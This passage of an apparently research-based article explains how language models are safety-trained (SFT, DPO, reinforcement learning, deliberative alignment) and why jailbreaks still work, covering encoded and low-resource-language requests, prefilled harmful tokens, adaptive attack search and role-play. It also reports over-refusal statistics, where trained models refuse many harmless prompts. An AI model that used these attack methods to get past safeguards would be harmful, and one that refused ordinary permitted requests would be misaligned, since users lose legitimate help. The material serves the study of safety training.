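None of these experiments tested SFT on safe completions alone. In its post, Sarvam AI mentions safety data only for the SFT stage and doesn't say whether later stages included any. OpenAI's results therefore support the kind of answer Sarvam AI may have chosen more than the way Sarvam AI taught it. Sarvam AI also doesn't say whether its "safe completions" offer partial help, as OpenAI's do, or are just safe answers.

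### Why a developer might still prefer refusals

In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. This would fit the made-up scores above, where an answer that goes slightly too far scores higher than any fully safe answer. A developer can reduce this incentive by penalising small violations more heavily, but this would also weaken the incentive to offer partial help.

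A refusal is also easier to check. A judge can recognise one from a sentence or two, while a safe completion may contain several paragraphs of accurate information, any of which could include a detail that the policy forbids. Spotting it takes good knowledge of the subject. Refusals are therefore the more cautious training target for a developer whose judge is weak in some languages.

Even OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when the user has clearly stated an intent to do harm, including when they ask for general information that the model would give to someone else. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a middle position for harmful requests in general. Its model refuses the same requests as before but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This avoids the hardest judgments about partial help, but it does not help a legitimate user whose dual-use question is refused.

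### Who writes the answers

Human writers can apply a policy with knowledge that no current judge or teacher model has. A writer in India who knows the law on fetal sex disclosure would immediately notice the problem with the clinic question. But people write slowly, and each new round of mined prompts needs new answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes heavy dependence on human-labelled data as a major challenge for standard safety training. Writers may also disagree about what the policy allows, in which case the model trains on contradictory answers to similar prompts.

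A stronger model can write thousands of answers quickly. The developer puts the relevant policy text before each prompt, has the model answer, and uses a judge with access to the same policy to reject unsafe answers. The main requirements are computing power and access to a capable model. Any error the judge misses goes into the training data, and the stronger model is likely to repeat it across many similar prompts.

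*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning and answers from seven teacher models, all of them reasoning models and some smaller than the students they taught. The largest teachers gave the fewest harmful answers to the training prompts, but a larger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student, even after reinforcement learning.

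Training on a weak teacher's answers can also reduce the student's general abilities. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher lost about half of its performance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the student imitate everything in the target answer, including clumsy reasoning unrelated to safety. A developer therefore has to check how the answers affect the model's other abilities, even if every answer is safe.

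A model can also supply its own target answers, because many jailbreaks work only some of the time. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had Meta's Llama 3 8B answer each of 5,000 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset 64 times. Three judge models labelled each answer harmful or safe by majority vote. If a prompt drew both kinds of answer, the researchers picked one of the safe ones at random as the target.

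This method needs no human writer or stronger model, but it needs 320,000 answers and 960,000 judgments for each model trained. It produced 2,388 training pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Another 2,607 prompts never drew a harmful answer, so there was nothing to correct, and five always drew one, so there was no safe answer to train on. Losing five prompts is a small loss, but they were the ones on which the model most needed help. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 99% of the time, 64 attempts have about a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of producing no safe one.

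The clinic question would probably drop out of this process even if the judges knew Indian law. If the model didn't know the law, the judges would label all its answers harmful, leaving no safe answer to use as a training target. Training on the model's own answers can make an occasional good response more frequent, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks.

Training targets generated by the model also reproduce its habits. The judges checked for harm but not quality, so a curt refusal was as acceptable a target as a helpful safe completion. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. They sampled four responses to each prompt, hoping to get a full answer. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, so if refusals had been spread evenly across prompts, all four attempts would have failed for about one prompt in 1,000. Instead,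 about 9% of prompts got no usable answer because the refusals were concentrated on certain prompts. For those prompts, the model had no good example of its own to learn from.

Sarvam AI doesn't say whether people or models wrote its safety answers.

### What the SFT loss teaches

SFT lowers the same loss no matter who writes the answer. The loss is the sum of −log *p* over the answer's tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token. The model receives the prompt as input, but the loss excludes the prompt's tokens. Including them would also train the model to write jailbreaks.

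In this example, a refusal is three tokens long, and the model initially gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The table shows the loss on this refusal before training and after training has raised those probabilities.

| Token of the target answer | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| "can't" | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
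| "help" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole answer | 0.36 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

Before training, the losses add up to about 1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36 for this exact refusal, since $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$. After training, the model gives it 81% of the time. The upward push on each token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so training has the most effect on the tokens that had the lowest probability. The push is five times as strong for "I" as for "help".

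The loss doesn't include the harmful answer, so SFT makes that answer less likely only by making the target answer more likely. For example, if the harmful answer begins with "Sure", that token might have a 40% chance of coming first before training. Once training raises the probability of "I", the target's first token, to 90%, "Sure" can have at most 10%, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 100%. SFT also doesn't train the model to stop if it has already written "Sure", since every term in the loss assumes that the answer so far matches the target.

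A low loss also doesn't show why the model refuses. It may have learned to recognise the harmful request, or it may refuse any long prompt with a role-play in it. Either would produce the same refusal and the same loss on this example. Gupta and colleagues found that training only on jailbreaks and safe answers made their models refuse most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. OpenAI similarly says that one reason its models don't fully follow the Model Spec is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

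A safe target answer might run to 300 tokens, and the loss in supervised fine-tuning measures how well the model predicts each one. The loss doesn't reward an equally good answer that says the same thing in different words, so much of the training teaches the model one writer's phrasing.

### DPO and reinforcement learning on the same prompts

Preference optimisation (DPO) uses a pair of answers to the same prompt *x*, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. Its loss is

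$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the current model's probability of giving an answer, $p_0$ is its probability before this training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the difference. The search kept each mined prompt because it drew a harmful answer, so the harmful half of the pair is already available. DPO uses that answer, which SFT discards, to directly make the harmful response less likely.

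However, DPO only compares the two answers. At the start of training, the expression in brackets is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the harmful one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the safe answer becomes half as likely and the harmful one an eighth as likely. In that case, some other answer has become more likely, and nobody has checked whether it is good.

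Reinforcement learning doesn't need a finished answer for each prompt. Wallace and colleagues write in their paper on GPT-Red, OpenAI's attack model, that SFT needs fully labelled demonstrations, while reinforcement learning uses malicious prompts and reinforces safe behaviour. The model being trained writes its own answers and a judge scores them, so many different answers can earn a high score. The developer doesn't have to write target answers but has to generate and score new answers throughout training.

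The judge matters even more in reinforcement learning than in SFT, where developers can inspect the target answers before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers, and training reinforces those that score well, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge doesn't account for Indian law, a helpful list of clinics gets a high score every time, and the model becomes more likely to give it.

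Reinforcement learning can also fail on the hardest prompts. GRPO compares each answer's score with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight answers that are all equally harmful. The model can still learn from such a prompt through SFT if a person or another model has written a safe answer.

| Method | What each mined prompt needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | One finished answer | Copies wording and mistakes along with the policy |
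| DPO | A better and a worse answer | Can improve the comparison while making both answers less likely |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to score the model's answers | Follows the judge's mistakes, and needs some answers to score better than others |

Developers often combine these methods. OpenAI first uses SFT to give the model reasonable starting behaviour, then refines it with reinforcement learning. After SFT, the model produces enough safe answers for its answers to receive different scores.

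### Training the model to reason about the policy

In ordinary SFT, the model is trained on prompts and answers but not on the rules that connect them. OpenAI argues that the model then has to infer the rules from examples, which takes a lot of data and produces poorly placed boundaries. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment to teach the rules directly. The method is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

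OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It then builds and uses the training set as follows:

1. Put the policy text for the relevant category in front of each safety prompt.
2. Have the model write a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. Use a judge with access to the policy to filter out poor examples.
4. Remove the policy text and run SFT on the prompt, chain of thought and answer.
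5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can see the policy to score the answers.

Step 4 makes the model learn the policy. The model had access to the rules when it wrote the examples, but during training it has to predict the same reasoning from the prompt alone. It can therefore lower the loss only by learning which rules apply and what they contain. The loss is the same SFT loss as before, with the chain of thought counted as part of the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus a chain of thought. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, also used written principles to produce training data. According to OpenAI, Constitutional AI trained the model only on the resulting labels, not on the principles themselves.

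In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher for help evading the police. OpenAI's o1 decoded the message in its chain of thought, identified the attempt to get round its rules, went through the relevant policy and refused. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. It also reported good results on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, which is consistent with the model having learned the rules and not just the examples.

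Pathmanathan and Huang found that a model's older behaviour can survive deliberative alignment. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt from small models trained this way. For a substantial share of the prompts on which a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers often contained safety reasoning too. Unsafe answers were also closer than safe ones to the original model's answers, as measured by the models' internal activity.

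The researchers used this to pick the one of the eight answers whose internal activity least resembled the original model's. This lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful prompts. The method still worked after reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the old behaviour either. It requires generating eight answers to every prompt, and it lowered the models' scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test.

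Sarvam AI's two models also reason before they answer. The company does not say whether its safety data included reasoning about the specification or only final answers.

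## What the training gains and what it costs

Training a model on harmful prompts paired with safe answers makes it give fewer harmful answers, and this can take surprisingly little data. It also tends to make the model refuse harmless requests. How often it does so depends largely on what else is in the training set.

### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured both effects in an early experiment. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions with answers, then fine-tuned small models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, on each mixture. The safety prompts were direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers to these prompts, and most were refusals.

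Without safety examples in its training data, LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made its answers much less harmful, as scored by a model trained on human ratings. General ability barely changed. Even with 2,000 safety examples, accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 77.1% on a test of yes-or-no questions and from 79.7% to 79.3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

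Those tests contain few prompts that a cautious model would mistake for harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues therefore also tried 50 harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of them.

A model trained on harmful requests phrased as questions still obeyed harmful instructions more often than one trained on requests phrased as instructions. Both results suggest that the model had partly learned to react to the form of a prompt, so it missed some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones.

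### Test sets for over-refusal

The 50 harmless prompts came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test set that researchers still use. The full set has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including prompts that use words with two meanings or figures of speech, and prompts about violence in video games. It also has 200 harmful prompts with nearly the same wording, to catch models that answer everything.

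The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with Meta's original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put violent or criminal words in a safe context, such as a game. Without the standing instructions, it fully refused 14% of all the harmless prompts and partly refused 16%. A model from Mistral refused almost none of them, but it complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases.

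XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts properly. They built a larger test by having a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The resulting test has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

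### Training on the hardest prompts

Gupta and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of training a model on jailbreaks. They tried 5,000 jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B and could use the 2,388 that drew both harmful and safe answers. They ranked these by harmful rate, the share of a prompt's 64 rollouts that the judges labelled harmful, and trained the model on the top half, 1,194 prompts. The top half still included prompts with harmful rates as low as about 9%, or 6 rollouts in 64, and only 115 prompts had a rate of 80% or more. The researchers expected little benefit from the bottom half because most of its prompts had succeeded three times or fewer.

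For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on a random half of the usable prompts and on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. They also made mixed versions, in which jailbreaks alternated with harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks and were paired with helpful answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, converted to counts per 1,000 test prompts.

| Training data | Harmful answers to 1,000 jailbreaks | Refusals of 1,000 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of 1,000 ordinary harmless prompts |
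|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 115 | 224 | 45 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 128 | 324 | 47 |
| Hardest half | 21 | 838 | 320 |
| Random half | 31 | 786 | 357 |
| Hardest half, mixed one for one | 51 | 490 | 143 |
| Random half, mixed one for one | 79 | 300 | 167 |

Training on the hardest half cut the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to 2.1%, a relative fall of 82%. This is close to the 84.7% fall that MART reached over four rounds by its own automatic scores. But refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. Per 1,000 prompts of each kind, the training prevented 94 harmful answers and caused 614 extra refusals.

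With the one-for-one mixture, ASR was 5.1% and the refusal rate was 49.0%. The model trained on it gave 64 fewer harmful answers and 266 more refusals than the original model. Mixing reduced the safety gain by about a third and the added refusals by more than half.

Unlike real traffic, these counts give equal weight to jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Suppose a model receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are jailbreaks, 1,000 are harmless but look like jailbreaks, and the rest are ordinary harmless requests. At the rates in the table, training on the hardest half would prevent about 9 harmful answers and cause about 27,800 extra refusals. The mixed version would prevent about 6 and cause about 10,000. Nearly all the extra refusals would be of ordinary requests, so a small rise in the refusal rate for those can matter more than a large rise for harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

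### What the control runs show

Any further training can disturb a model's behaviour, so one copy was given the same amount of training only on ordinary harmless prompts to test whether this explained the extra refusals. Its refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts rose by 10 percentage points, compared with 61 for the copy trained on the hardest half of the jailbreaks. Its refusals of ordinary harmless prompts rose by 0.2 points, compared with 27.5.

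The attack data therefore caused most of the over-refusal, though fine-tuning in general may account for part of the rise on jailbreak-like prompts. The researchers repeated the procedure on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and the pattern was even clearer. It refused 14.3% of jailbreak-like harmless prompts before fine-tuning, 17.6% after the control run, and 90.0% after training on the hardest half.

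Some of the 3-billion-parameter model's safety gain on WildJailbreak may not have required attack data. The control run, which trained only on ordinary harmless prompts, reduced its ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, while training on the hardest half reduced it to 1.1%. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken the safety training a model already has. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, the control run raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ASR from 1.1% to 6.8%.

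### Hardest half or random half

Training on the hardest half of the prompts did not beat training on a random half on every measure. Without mixing, the difference in ASR was small. The larger model's ASR was 2.1% with the hardest half and 3.1% with the random half, and the smaller model's was 1.1% and 0.9%. Both selections had brought ASR so low that there was little left to improve.

The difference was clearer after mixing. For the larger model, ASR was 5.1% with the hardest half and 7.9% with the random half; for the smaller model, it was 3.4% and 6.8%. Choosing the hardest prompts thus reduced successful attacks by between a third and a half compared with choosing prompts at random.

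Both models refused fewer jailbreak-like harmless prompts after mixed training on the random half than on the hardest half. The rate was 30.0% rather than 49.0% for the larger model, and 52.4% rather than 66.2% for the smaller one. For the larger model, switching from the hardest half to a random one would mean 28 more harmful answers per 1,000 jailbreaks but 190 fewer refusals per 1,000 jailbreak-like harmless prompts. On ordinary harmless prompts, neither selection did better for both models.

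Gupta and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on the hardest prompts pushes the model towards blanket refusal, while training on a broader selection teaches it finer distinctions. A developer who is already mining prompts can adjust the balance by keeping different ones, without running another search.

### How much weight these results can bear

Both models are 2024 releases from Meta's Llama 3 family. The researchers chose to stop at half the usable prompts after looking at how the harmful rates were distributed, and a different stopping point could give a different balance.

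The WildJailbreak test prompts closely resemble the training prompts because the same program produced both. On a second set of jailbreaks, WildGuardMix, the original 8-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 3.2%. Training on the hardest half alone reduced this to 0.3%, but with mixing it was 2.9%, hardly better than no training. Training on a random half with mixing raised it to 4.4%. The smaller model did improve when trained on the hardest half with mixing, from 6.5% to 1.8%. Mixing clearly limits the damage to helpfulness, but the evidence that it keeps the safety gain is weaker than the WildJailbreak figures suggest.

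The same three judge models chose the training answers and scored the test, so any error they share would affect both. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), all ten safety classifiers lost accuracy on new prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, from the same series as one of Gupta and colleagues' judges, labelled only 48.4% of the prompts correctly. Gupta and colleagues' labels may be considerably better, because they used the judges on answers rather than prompts and took a majority vote.

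Judges are more reliable at identifying refusals than harmful answers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judges from different companies to score 21 open models. The over-refusal rates they measured correlated at 0.99, but the harmful-answer rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge found harmful answers ten times as often as the other. The rise in refusals is therefore probably the more reliable of Gupta and colleagues' two main findings.

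### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Adding more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may reduce over-refusal further than a one-for-one mixture of about 2,400 prompts did. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak. The safety examples were split equally among direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless prompts resembling direct harmful requests, and harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks. They also trained versions without some of these kinds of example.

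| Safety data added | ASR, jailbreaks | ASR, direct requests | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests and their look-alikes | 57.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks and their look-alikes | 2.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Both harmful kinds, no look-alikes | 0.2% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The second row shows why developers mine attacks. Training on direct requests almost eliminated harmful answers to them but left the model open to most jailbreaks. Training only on jailbreaks and their look-alikes left the model open to some direct requests, though this weakness was milder. These results support Sarvam AI's decision to combine standard risk scenarios with mined attacks.

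The model refused 54.4% of harmless jailbreak-like prompts when trained without the look-alikes and 1.6% when trained with them. Including them raised ASR on jailbreaks by only 1.5 percentage points. The fully trained model also kept its general ability, scoring slightly lower than the untrained one on an instruction-following test and higher on a conversation test.

Several differences could explain why this result is so much better than the 49.0% in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Jiang and colleagues used about 40 times as many look-alikes, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. They also started from a model that had not yet learned to refuse, whereas Llama 3 8B already refused 22.4% of such prompts. Their test prompts came from the same source as the training data, so the 1.6% is probably lower than it would be on other prompts. On human-written jailbreaks from another collection, ASR fell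 substantially, from 66% to 14%, but remained well above 1.7%.

To limit over-refusal, the harmless look-alike prompts have to resemble the harmful training prompts closely. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how a model learns to associate cues in harmful prompts with refusal, and then refuses harmless prompts that contain the same cues. Training on harmless prompts with matching cues weakens the association. In one experiment, this kept over-refusal down while the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 84.6% to 9.7%. Less similar harmless prompts led to more refusals and a lower attack success rate.

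A developer that trains on its own list of local risks also needs to write local look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. A model trained to refuse to help find an Indian clinic that will disclose the sex of a fetus might also start refusing expectant parents who ask what a routine scan can detect. General harmless prompts would do little to prevent that. Sarvam AI doesn't mention harmless look-alikes in its account of the safety data.

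### Results on larger models

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to train Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They looked for requests that the model refused when they were made directly but fulfilled inside a jailbreak. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to give the jailbreak the same answer it had given the direct request. This took about 1,000 examples per model.

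After the training, Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack success rate (ASR) on ClearHarm requests placed in jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. Its refusal rate rose from 1.9% to 26.9% on harmless jailbreak-like prompts and from 10.5% to 22.1% on XSTest. Preference optimisation (DPO) on the same kind of data gave a similar ASR of 3.5%, but a higher refusal rate of 36.2% on the harmless jailbreak-like prompts. The trade-off therefore also exists in a much more capable model than Llama 3 8B, although Gemini 2.5 Flash is now several versions old.

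The increase in over-refusal did not depend only on model size. The attack success rate against Google's open 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3 27B, fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 2.9% to 10.6%. Its refusal rate on XSTest didn't change. Irpan and colleagues note that some other training settings for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

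The researchers also added no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that including such prompts in a suitable mixture would fix the over-refusal. The Llama results make a large reduction likely, but the experiment did not test this on Gemini. The test had only 105 jailbreak-like harmless prompts, so the true refusal rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash could plausibly be between 18% and 36%. Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. On a sample of cases chosen to be difficult, the researchers agreed with it 91% of the time about harm and 79% of the time about refusals.

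The trade-off can be steep with a different kind of training. *TRACE* (2026) tested a method for resisting attacks spread over several turns, with a setting that controls how strongly it penalises unsafe behaviour. Raising this setting on Llama 3.1 8B reduced average ASR from 31.3% to 23.6% but increased refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 12.2% to 47.5%, so over-refusal rose by between four and five percentage points for each point that ASR fell.

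### Whether safer models have to refuse more

Comparisons between finished models conflict on whether safer models also refuse more harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how often they refused harmful prompts and by how often they refused harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, so models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers.

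Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Both of Cui and colleagues' measures are refusal rates, so a model that refuses readily ranks high on both. Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, which a model can avoid without refusing, for example by correcting a hateful premise. The studies also covered different models, and neither compared the same model before and after safety training, so a weak correlation between models doesn't rule out a steep trade-off within one training run.

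A model can refuse few harmless prompts and also give few harmful answers. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful ones. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, did badly on both measures, refusing 40.7% of harmless prompts and giving harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. All the prompts were in English, so these figures don't measure how either model behaves in Hindi or Chinese.

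## Why attacks still get past the training

A model can do well on its developer's safety tests and still give harmful answers to attacks that the tests left out. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which point to different remedies.

### Attackers can go outside the training sample

Safety training covers a finite set of prompts, and an attacker can try others. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why some of the others usually work.

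They called the first one "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These aims are normally compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, for example by adding harmless-looking instructions that the model can't follow if it also refuses. Training has rewarded both following instructions and refusing harmful requests, so the model sometimes complies when it should refuse.

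The second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand languages, codes and formats in which it was never trained to refuse. It may then competently answer a harmful request written in one of these forms, such as a request translated into a low-resource language.

Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' own red-teaming. When the researchers asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. But for every request, at least one attack worked on each model.

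Training a model to refuse one kind of attack can leave it open to others. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and none of the role-play attacks worked on it, including one that succeeded against GPT-4 on 75% of requests. But a combination of other techniques succeeded against Claude on 84% of requests. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it had probably learned to reject the format as much as the harm.

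Greater ability can create new weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't decode requests written in one common text encoding, so it gave few harmful answers. GPT-4 could decode them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models will keep acquiring abilities like this, and that safety training has to cover each new ability.

Safety training also has to cover combinations of attack techniques. Thirty simple techniques make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, too many to collect examples of by hand. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist separately.

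Training may not need to include every combination of tactics. Training on WildTeaming's random mixtures of tactics made a model much more resistant to human-written jailbreaks from another collection, although about one in seven still worked. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 are very old models, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the argument about unfamiliar forms doesn't depend on those rates.

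### Attackers can adapt to the defence

Most of Wei and colleagues' attacks were fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to the particular defence and have plenty of computing power. Most of the defences had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations. The attack programs proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempt. ASR rose above 90% for most of the defences.

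Three of the 12 defences train the model on examples of attacks, and attacks still got past all three. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and an attacker trained with reinforcement learning reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% against it on HarmBench. The other two are meant to stop prompt injection. MetaSecAlign had an ASR of 2% on a fixed set of attacks and 96% against an adaptive search, while StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Only the Circuit Breakers result bears directly on refusing harmful requests.

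People also found attacks that automated search missed. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because the competition had more than 500 participants.

However, these attackers had unusual resources. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large computing budget because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Many people who want harmful answers would give up much sooner, and a defence that stops them is worth having.

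One person's successful attack can spread. In *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI notes that people with little skill can reuse a single fixed attack across many requests. A developer can retrain or filter a model it hosts, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Sarvam AI's open weights have the same limitation.

### Training may change only the first few tokens

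The failures so far concern which prompts the training covers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examined which part of the answer the training changes. It compared safety-trained models with their original pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that their predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

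This matters because a language model chooses each token in light of the ones before it. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a prompt *x* is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the rest follows with probability 0.8, for a total of 40%. If training lowers the first number to 0.01 and leaves the second alone, the total falls to 0.8%. The model looks 50 times safer, but if anything gets it past the first token, it still completes the harmful answer 80% of the time.

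Qi and colleagues tested the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started its answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model that had learned only to begin its answers with such a phrase would therefore pass many ordinary safety tests.

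Conversely, the safety-trained chat version almost never gave a harmful answer to these requests when asked directly, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. Recent models can have the same kind of weakness. In FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) measured compliance of 0.3% with direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack.

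*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why SFT and DPO would have this effect. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, even a model without safety training can predict much of what follows. Training has little to correct there, so it mostly changes the model's predictions for the tokens that start the refusal. SFT pushes harder on less probable tokens, so a token with a probability of 0.05 gets 19 times the push of one with a probability of 0.95.

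Their proof assumes that the untrained model becomes almost certain of each later token. In their measurements on two Llama models, the average probability rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The explanation therefore accounts for training affecting the early tokens much more strongly, but it doesn't show that the later ones are unaffected.

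### Teaching a model to recover

Ordinary training data contains no examples of answers that start harmfully and then stop, because no human writer would produce them. Qi and colleagues constructed such examples from 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, which taught the model to refuse even after a harmful start. They also trained the model on its own earlier answers to harmless prompts to preserve its usefulness.

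| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for picking tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The gains were smaller for attacks that the new examples didn't imitate. The model's win rate in a general comparison with an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

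Lyu and colleagues then tested recovery training against harmful text that appeared partway through a refusal. With 50 harmful tokens, a model trained to recover from bad openings had an ASR of 9.0% when the harmful text came first and 22.3% when it came later. A model trained only on ordinary refusals had an ASR of 80.4% in both cases. Recovery training helped in both positions, but the model's learned ability to recover depended partly on where the harmful text appeared.

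The researchers' own method trains the model to recover from many points in the answer. For each training example, a program tries 32 positions and picks the one from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully. This lowered the ASR for later harmful text to 3.4%, while the ASR for harmful openings was 11.0%, about the same as with the earlier remedy. The researchers call the method a first attempt. They designed both the new attack and the training that counters it, so the 3.4% is probably a favourable figure.

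### Later fine-tuning can undo safety training

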